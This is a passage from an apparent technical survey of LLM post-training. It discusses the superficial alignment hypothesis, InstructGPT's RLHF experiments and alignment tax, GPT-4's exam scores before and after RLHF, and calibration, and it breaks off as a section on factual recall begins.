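*LIMA* did not define "superficial" precisely. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) proposed a definition in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues call any gain superficial if a model can get it from changes to the output layer alone, since the earlier layers still process the text as before.

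They trained only the output layer of Llama-2 base models to match the token probabilities of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's finished assistant, and measured how much of the assistant's improvement this recovered. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, along with those for a copy tuned on LIMA's data and a base model with a URIAL prompt. URIAL, from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, is a few-shot prompt with well-styled examples.

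| Test | Base model | URIAL prompt | LIMA's examples | New output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K), % correct | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| TruthfulQA, % truthful and informative | 34 | 41 | 42 | 66 | 68 |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench), % harmful answers | 66 | 7 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxigen, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of that in truthfulness and 58% of that in maths. The shares varied between models, and for truthfulness the layer recovered 94% in the smaller model and 67% in the larger one.

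On one problem, the new output layer improved the model's layout enough to fix its method, but not its arithmetic. The model had to work out the total for a customer buying three kinds of pastry. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it set out the steps properly and got $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694.

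Safety was entirely superficial by this definition, and a short prompt achieved most of it. Yet tuning on LIMA's examples made the model more harmful, probably because only 13 of the 1,000 dealt with harmful requests. A few examples can be enough to change a behaviour, but only if they demonstrate it.

### Measuring an ability by the length of a program

Chen and colleagues' percentages depend on defining superficial changes as those confined to the output layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) see no reason to limit the definition this way. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, they instead measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it performs a task well.

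They start with a task, which consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. For GSM8K, the inputs are maths problems and a correct answer scores 1. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. Two quantities follow, where δ is a target score and θ stands for a model's weights:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program when it can use the model θ for free

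A program that solves 90% of maths problems without a language model would have to handle English, plan the steps and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. With a good model, the program might need little more than a prompt. The difference in length is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes the remaining program short for many tasks that would otherwise require a long one.

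No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues constructed short programs in three ways:

- a program that adds instructions or worked examples to the prompt
- a program that contains some training examples and tunes the model on them before answering
- a program that contains a small set of extra weights and attaches them to the model

The program's length is the size of its code plus the prompt, examples or weights, excluding standard software libraries. The researchers compress any text using the model's own predictions. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds very little to the program's length.

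With no adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. One of the resulting programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs were not substantially better.

These results are compatible with the power law, since a small amount of information can produce most of a model's improvement in score while the last few points may take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore argue that slow saturation does not refute the hypothesis. But they decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial, which makes their version useful for comparing models but hard to disprove.

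### Program length before and after post-training

The researchers also compared models before any training, after pretraining and after post-training. With random weights, the best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo3 7B was 1.1%. After pretraining it was 67.6%, but reaching that score took a program of about 625 kilobytes. The smaller SmolLM3 3B needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score, 58.4%.

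After post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference on maths or instruction following. For Olmo3 7B on maths, that threshold is about 500 times lower than before post-training. Post-training also raised the best scores, with SmolLM3's rising from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following.

Part of the reduction could come from the post-training data, which for both models included training material for these two benchmarks. Each program length is also only an upper limit, so someone might still find a short program that gets 82.8% from the pretrained SmolLM3.

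### Does making an ability easy to reach count as adding it?

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a practical criterion. They count training as elicitation if it makes common a behaviour that the base model could already produce within a realistic number of attempts, and as capability creation if the behaviour was previously out of practical reach.

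Elicitation can still look dramatic. Suppose a base model gives the right answer once in 200 attempts and the same wrong answer the other 199 times. Under the RLHF objective with β = 0.1, the right answer becomes as likely as the wrong one if its reward is just 0.53 higher. If its reward is 1 higher, it becomes about 110 times as likely. This counts as elicitation under the criterion, although a user who asks only once would see a model that used to fail and now succeeds.

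One experiment supports a narrow role for supervised examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) gave the small base model OLMo-2-1B eight examples of an answer layout, each containing a made-up sum with a wrong result. They then trained it on GSM8K with RLVR. It solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% when the supervised stage used thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% with no supervised stage. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, so the exact ranking may be partly noise. But the model clearly needed to learn the layout, and the examples did not need correct reasoning to teach it. The model's reasoning improved during reinforcement learning on thousands of problems.

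*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the hypothesis further and argues that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining did not provide. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter model from random weights, without pretraining, on about 2.6 million coding questions with worked answers. It solved 51% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test. A pretrained model solved 60% with the same tuning and less than 10% without it.

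This contradicts the strong claim, at least for tasks that need little knowledge of the world. It is much weaker evidence about LIMA, because the tuning covered about 100 billion tokens, compared with 750,000 in LIMA's training set. At that scale, post-training differs from pretraining mostly in content. The skills were also narrow. Models tuned only on code or only on maths did poorly at the other, even when they had been fully pretrained.

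*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) looked inside models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. For statements containing a negation, the probes could separate true from false almost perfectly in every model tested, yet several base models answered badly. Post-training fixed their answers. When the models had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, the probes again worked well, but post-training made the answers less accurate on average. In both cases, training mainly changed how the model used information it already had. Laubrock traced the changes to early layers for authorship and middle layers for negation, so they were not confined to the output layer.

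LIMA claims that a small set of examples is enough to tune a pretrained model. This holds for layout and conversational manner, which a few dozen to a thousand good examples can largely teach, but not for maths and multi-hop questions, where accuracy keeps rising through thousands of examples. LIMA's broader hypothesis, that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, is harder to reject because much of that rise could still come from making existing abilities more reliable.

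Whether greater reliability counts as a new ability depends on the purpose. An ability that appears once in 200 attempts is close to useless to someone using an assistant, so post-training that makes it reliable is a real gain. For a developer deciding whether to publish a base model's weights, however, the model already has the ability if anyone can draw it out with a few hundred bytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure in such decisions to estimate how much easier a release would make a dangerous task.

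## InstructGPT: human feedback against a hundredfold larger model

LIMA was tuned only on example answers. More than a year earlier, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with both example answers and RLHF. In the best-known result, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Both models are long out of date, but Lambert describes InstructGPT's three-stage recipe as the foundation of modern RLHF. The experiment also remains informative because the researchers measured preference, truthfulness and benchmark scores on the same models.

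### Prompts, raters and models

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for testing models. About 46% asked the model to generate text, such as a short story or an advertisement, and at least 96% were in English.

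Each training stage had its own set of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 13,000, and the raters wrote nearly 90% of them because customers had rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The reward model learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 customer prompts and no further human labels.

The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three, because training a 175-billion-parameter one was sometimes unstable. OpenAI released slightly different versions to customers, trained on the same feedback, so the published results don't apply exactly to the product.

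Raters prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The high win rates are therefore harder to attribute to the model simply learning the test's instructions.

### What raters preferred

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71% (±4 points). To get good answers from GPT-3, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt, and they kept the one whose answers got the highest scores from the reward model.

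The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had left out of training. But the customers had written them for an InstructGPT model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with customer prompts written for GPT-3, and the results were similar.

Human raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. The smaller model was still much weaker by other measures. With worked examples in the prompt, it chose the right continuation on HellaSwag 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the large GPT-3. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it scored 58 and GPT-3 scored 70. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. That is a fair summary for the prompts OpenAI's customers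 were sending, but the small model had mainly become better at following instructions.

### Prompting, example answers and RLHF

The researchers found a clear improvement at each step, from GPT-3 alone to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, then to SFT, then to RLHF, but it is harder to say how much each step contributed.

One way to estimate how much prompting and RLHF each contributed is to convert the win rates into score differences with the Bradley-Terry formula. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a good prompt corresponds to a lead of 0.9. By this measure, the prompt closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any training. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model in 73% of comparisons, a lead of 1.0 point, so RLHF accounts for more than half of the gap.

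These shares imply that SFT adds nothing beyond a good prompt, although the researchers' own ratings put the SFT model ahead of few-shot GPT-3. The margins of error can explain some of this discrepancy. The formula also fits these data poorly. It predicts that raters would choose InstructGPT over GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data 87% of the time, but they did so 78% of the time. Prompting and RLHF both appear to produce large gains, while the size of the gain from SFT is uncertain. RLHF also started from a model already trained on example answers, so its share does not show what it could have done alone.

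### Truthfulness and invented content

Ouyang and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. Some of the questions were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, but InstructGPT kept most of its lead on the rest.

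The improvement depended heavily on the prompt. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, an automatic grader marked 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers as truthful and informative, 27% of the SFT model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT's score fell to 32%.

Raters also checked for invented content in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where an answer should use only information from the prompt. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

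However, the SFT model did better than InstructGPT on this measure. The rates OpenAI published, averaged over model sizes, were 41% for GPT-3, 8% for SFT and 17% for InstructGPT. The paper gives a slightly different figure for InstructGPT, 21%. Raters liked InstructGPT's answers more than the SFT model's, but they contained invented material about twice as often. Length may be part of the reason. Half of the example answers that raters wrote for their own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, and a model that imitates short answers has fewer chances to make things up. The researchers did not test this explanation.

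TruthfulQA scores showed the reverse pattern, improving little with SFT and a lot with RLHF. So "truthfulness" in these results covers at least two behaviours, avoiding popular myths and keeping to a source, which improved at different stages.

InstructGPT also made mistakes that may come from the feedback. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Few training prompts contained a false premise, so it had little chance to learn to reject one.

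### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is any loss of ability that comes from training a model to behave as people want. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested for one using only a prompt that set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt made small models worse at coding but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model showed an alignment tax, a drop in benchmark scores after training on human feedback. The table gives Ouyang and colleagues' results for models of this size. HellaSwag scores are the percentage of correct choices, and translation scores are BLEU. The other two tests use F1, which combines precision and recall over the words of an answer. DROP requires some reasoning about a passage, often with numbers.

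| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
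| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF alone lowered all of these scores, and SFT lowered all but one. But on another benchmark, RTE, which tests whether a conclusion follows from a passage, RLHF alone raised the zero-shot score from 56% to 70%.

Some of the loss may come from the format of the answers. Suppose the correct answer to a DROP question is three words long, and a model gives it in a twelve-word sentence. Recall is 100% but precision is 25%, so F1 is 0.4 although the answer is right. This could explain why SFT cut the zero-shot DROP score nearly in half but did no harm when worked examples showed the expected format. It can't explain the drop on HellaSwag, where the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed options.

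### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. They added a third term to the RLHF objective:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the last term rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well. The coefficient γ, set to 27.8, controls the term's weight. Training used eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. "InstructGPT" normally means the version trained with this mix.

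The pretraining mix hardly changed raters' preferences, and it recovered much of the performance lost to RLHF. In the zero-shot tests, it restored about four-fifths of the loss on SQuAD and two-thirds of the loss on translation, and it lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3, but it restored only about a seventh of the loss on DROP. OpenAI told customers that it did not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities. That was roughly true of the few-shot scores, apart from translation, but it overstated the zero-shot results.

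The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, since the penalty holds the model close to its starting point. Even with β at 100 times its usual value, the model did not fully recover on SQuAD and DROP, and its reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customer prompts, whereas pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text.

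Longer training brought back some of the alignment tax. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long with the pretraining mix, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. The extra training did not improve the answers.

### FLAN and T0 on customers' prompts

FLAN and T0 had improved accuracy on unfamiliar benchmark tasks, so OpenAI could have used their data instead of paying raters. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each dataset. They picked the best version of each tuned model with their own reward model, which should have favoured versions that suited customers' prompts. For FLAN, the reward stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

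Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. InstructGPT differed from both in its training data and in its use of RLHF. OpenAI's SFT model is a fairer comparison because it started from the same base model and had no RLHF. The FLAN version won 30% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the T0 version won 27%. People judging answers to customers' requests therefore preferred the model trained on around 13,000 prompts with answers from OpenAI's raters to those trained on a million benchmark examples. Both versions beat plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt.

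The researchers attribute the result mainly to differences between the tasks in public datasets and customers' requests. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Training a model to judge whether a film review is favourable teaches it little about writing a story. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

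Each method therefore looks best on prompts like those its developers trained on. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish benchmark scores for their FLAN and T0 versions, and the methods might have ranked differently on short questions with fixed answers. Lambert advises choosing training prompts that resemble the tasks the model will have to do.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Two raters who had produced training data agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, similar to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. Most comparisons in the training data recorded only one person's choice.

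To check whether InstructGPT had learned only this team's tastes, OpenAI hired a second team of raters who had produced no training data. The second team preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 70% of the time.

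OpenAI had selected the original team partly for agreement with its researchers, which could have inflated the agreement rate. But the second group had passed no screening test, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77%. Anthropic chose its raters for the quality of their writing. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), those raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

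The second group came from the same hiring companies as the first, so this is evidence about similar workers, not the public. Of the 19 OpenAI raters who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

Ouyang and colleagues say that the model learned the preferences of a specific group, not "human values" in general. The raters made the choices, but the researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled difficult cases. Customers supplied the prompts, and the raters had to guess what each customer wanted. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

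### What later work confirmed and qualified

New results soon cast doubt on the size of the alignment tax. In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF lowered benchmark scores in Anthropic's small models. In the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised zero-shot scores and left few-shot scores about the same. They did not mix in pretraining text to get this result, and they warned that research on small models alone could mislead.

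Model size can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI found losses in a model more than three times as large. The tests also differed, and Anthropic's average excluded SQuAD, DROP and translation, where InstructGPT's scores fell most after RLHF. Anthropic also skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, most of OpenAI's zero-shot loss had already appeared in the SFT model.

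Later work on open models found performance losses closer to OpenAI's. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as the reward rose, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Simple remedies such as stopping training early reduced these losses but also lowered the reward. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) describes a way to raise the reward and reduce the losses by repeatedly merging the model with the SFT model during training.

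More recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning often preserves a model's existing abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared the two methods by training models on new tasks and testing them on established benchmarks. As models improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, their benchmark scores hardly changed, even without a KL penalty, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes a similar difference to the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, which it was already fairly likely to produce, so each update changes it less than imitating someone else's text would.

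InstructGPT's scores on SQuAD and translation do not fit this pattern, since RLHF alone did far worse than SFT on both. The experiments in *RL's Razor* rewarded success at a well-defined task, whereas OpenAI's reward model scored answers to every kind of request. Training for a generally preferred style could affect unrelated tests more. The newer results therefore limit the scope of the 2022 finding but do not overturn it. The KL penalty has also become less common. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) notes that developers of reasoning models often weaken or remove it to encourage exploration, and warns that this may worsen forgetting.

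OpenAI's remedy was to add pretraining text to post-training. Other researchers did the reverse in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding post-training data to earlier training. The resulting models kept more of what they had learned when the researchers later fine-tuned them on something else.

Some recent training has caused no measurable loss of capability. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of a reinforcement learning mix with data meant to teach beneficial behaviour. The resulting model matched or beat one trained with the same compute on the ordinary mix, scoring 76% against 72% on GPQA's science questions and 31% against 23% on SWE-Bench Pro's coding tasks. This is a milder test than comparing a tuned model with its base model, because the run was also training other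 skills.

The tax can also be severe on one task and undetectable on another. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports the effects of DPO on three tasks over eight training runs. Performance fell by 0.6 points on extracting information, which was within noise, by 3.5 points on producing structured JSON data, and by 30 points on a routing task. The preference data covered JSON tasks directly but not extraction, so the amount of related training data did not predict the size of the drop.

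## GPT-4 before and after RLHF: exam scores, calibration and factual recall

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's benchmark scores unless OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4, a much stronger model than InstructGPT, had nearly the same average score on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF. However, post-training made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answer was right. Some later studies of newer models have found that tuning can also make a model worse at recalling facts.

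### Exam scores

OpenAI gave the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from US university admission tests to sommelier exams. Each prompt contained worked questions with explanations, and the model wrote an explanation for the new question before choosing a letter. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining.

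Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average score did. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The table shows the change in the number of right answers for six of these exams.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
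| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% | +9 |

Most of these changes are differences of a few questions, and some would probably disappear if OpenAI repeated the test, because the models wrote their explanations with some randomness. For AP English Literature, a test without images, the report gives the RLHF model 69.1% in one place and 72.7% in another, a difference of two questions. The scores therefore don't establish that RLHF made GPT-4 better at GRE maths and worse at SAT maths.

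The average also gives every exam the same weight, so a maths contest with 25 questions counts as much as the medical exam with 1,080. If every question counts equally instead, the gain of 0.3 points becomes a loss of about 0.2, though both changes are tiny.

### What an equal average can hide

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's results for each question, so its averages before and after RLHF don't show whether it answered the same questions correctly both times. A model that answers 740 of 1,000 questions correctly before and after training may have answered the same 740 each time. It may also have lost 100 right answers and gained 100 others, which would matter to someone who needed one of the lost answers.

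Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these changes separately in open models. They call a change from right to wrong "forgetting" and a change from wrong to right "backward transfer". Some answers change only because the model guesses, so they subtract the amount of forgetting that guessing would produce:

expected from guessing = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

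Here, a is accuracy and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates the share of lucky guesses before training, since a model that guesses among four options is right once for every three times it is wrong. The second factor is the share of wrong answers after training. With four options and 74% accuracy both times, the result is 0.26 / 3 × 0.26, or about 2.3%. Guessing alone would therefore change around 23 of the 1,000 answers from right to wrong, and as many from wrong to right.

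After this correction, the measured forgetting from instruction tuning Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models was low to moderate, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. The same training produced substantial gains in maths, and larger models forgot less. Harmon and colleagues warn that a model may still contain an answer it no longer gives when prompted. Their correction covers only guessing, so some of the remaining changes could come from randomness in the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

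Multiple-choice exams also don't measure much of what RLHF is meant to improve. The right answer is among the options, and OpenAI's worked examples showed the base model how to give it. The model did not have to interpret an unfamiliar request, decide how much to say or stop at a sensible point. GPT-4 also took free-response exams, but OpenAI did not compare the two versions on them because the free-response prompts were plain instructions, which would probably have favoured the RLHF model. Leaving out that comparison makes sense for a test of knowledge, but responding to plain instructions is a large part of what RLHF improves for users.

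RLHF did help on one multiple-choice test, TruthfulQA, which consists of questions about common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model did much better. For example, it rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of this gain could come from the model having seen them.

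### Medical questions

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports a more consistent loss. The researchers gained access to the GPT-4 base model and found that it generally scored 3 to 5 points higher than the released version. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers. The first three rows are official practice material for the US medical licensing exam (USMLE).

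| Test | Base, no examples | Released, no examples | Base, 5 examples | Released, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE Step 1 | 85.38 | 83.46 | 86.72 | 85.21 |
| USMLE Step 2 | 90.62 | 84.75 | 91.50 | 89.50 |
| USMLE Step 3 | 85.23 | 81.25 | 85.23 | 83.52 |
| MedQA, US, four options | 84.45 | 78.87 | 86.10 | 81.38 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 93.75 | 93.01 | 92.65 | 93.75 |

When the prompt included five examples, the base model's lead over the released model on the licensing material fell to 2 points or less. Some of the gap therefore came from how the released model handled prompts without examples. On MedQA, a larger collection of exam questions, the lead stayed near 5 points.

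These results are more consistent with OpenAI's than they appear from the headline figures. GPT-4's score on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment, the only medical exam in OpenAI's set and by far the largest exam overall, fell by 3.2 points after RLHF. Gains on other subjects cancelled out this drop in the average.

How the models answered might also matter. Nori and colleagues made them choose a letter immediately, whereas OpenAI let them write an explanation first, which could have helped the RLHF model more. But when Nori and colleagues tried a simple step-by-step prompt on the released GPT-4, it did not improve the answers to medical questions. They suggest that training for safety and instruction-following reduced accuracy somewhat, although their comparison cannot separate those two causes. The loss was small compared with the gain from GPT-3.5, which averaged 54% on the licensing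 self-assessment with five examples, to the released GPT-4, which averaged 87%.

### How to read a calibration curve

A calibration curve compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is usually the probability the model assigns to an answer's letter. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, then plot each group's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it.

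Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | On the diagonal |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points below it |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. This model is right 65% of the time overall, so it could reach an error of zero by reporting 65% confidence in every answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) therefore also discusses measures of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

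OpenAI plotted GPT-4's confidence in all four options for each question in part of MMLU. The base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right. After post-training, the two matched much less closely, and OpenAI described the damage to calibration as significant. RLHF left average exam accuracy almost unchanged, so the exam scores alone would not have shown the loss of calibration.

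The released model's confidence was still informative. Nori and colleagues found that, on the medical licensing questions, answers it gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. The researchers did not publish a calibration curve for the GPT-4 base model on these questions, so their result does not contradict OpenAI's.

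### Why pretraining and RLHF affect confidence differently

Pretraining penalises a model for assigning the wrong probabilities. The loss is −log of the probability the model gave the right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the one the model rates more likely is right 70% of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability of 90%, its average loss is 0.76. If it gives 70%, the average loss falls to 0.61. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the actual frequency.

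RLHF rewards a model for high-scoring answers, whether or not the probabilities it gives them match how often they are right. Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and the other 30%, and the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the solution to the RLHF objective raises the first answer's probability to about 95%. If that answer is still right only 70% of the time, the model has become overconfident.

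The same pattern appears when models answer in their own words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not.

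Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can adjust its confidence during pretraining only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is difficult when the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet produced. They prove parts of this argument and support all of it with experiments. If they are right, RLHF may not be the only cause of poor calibration in a reasoning model.

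### Calibration in newer models

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, even though the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not make confidence much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

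*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a less favourable result for supervised fine-tuning. It tracks high-confidence errors through the Tülu 3 recipe, starting from the base model. These errors rose from 63 (0.28% of answers) to 258 (1.16%) after supervised fine-tuning. Across the Llama and Mistral models in the study, DPO and RLVR then multiplied such errors by as much as 13.7.

Both results can be right, because supervised fine-tuning started from a base model in one case and from an overconfident tuned model in the other. The measures also differ. A model that becomes more confident in all its answers will give more right and wrong answers with high confidence, but a count of confident errors includes only the wrong ones.

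Developers may be able to restore some of the lost calibration after training. The method in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a base model to correct the confidence of its tuned version. The method requires access to both models, which users of commercial assistants rarely have.

Users also can't easily find out how well calibrated those assistants are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. They also point out that users see only the text of an answer, so a model's stated confidence may matter more to users than its token probabilities. In instruction-tuned models, stated confidence is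 sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities.

### Recalling facts without options

Exams test whether a model can recognise a right answer, which is easier than producing one from memory. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, October 2026) found a clear loss in recall after tuning. It describes Khalil and Mourad's entry in a competition to list facts from memory, using models of up to 32 billion parameters without web search or further training. The competition covered six kinds of fact, called relations, such as the area of a lake or the countries that border another country.

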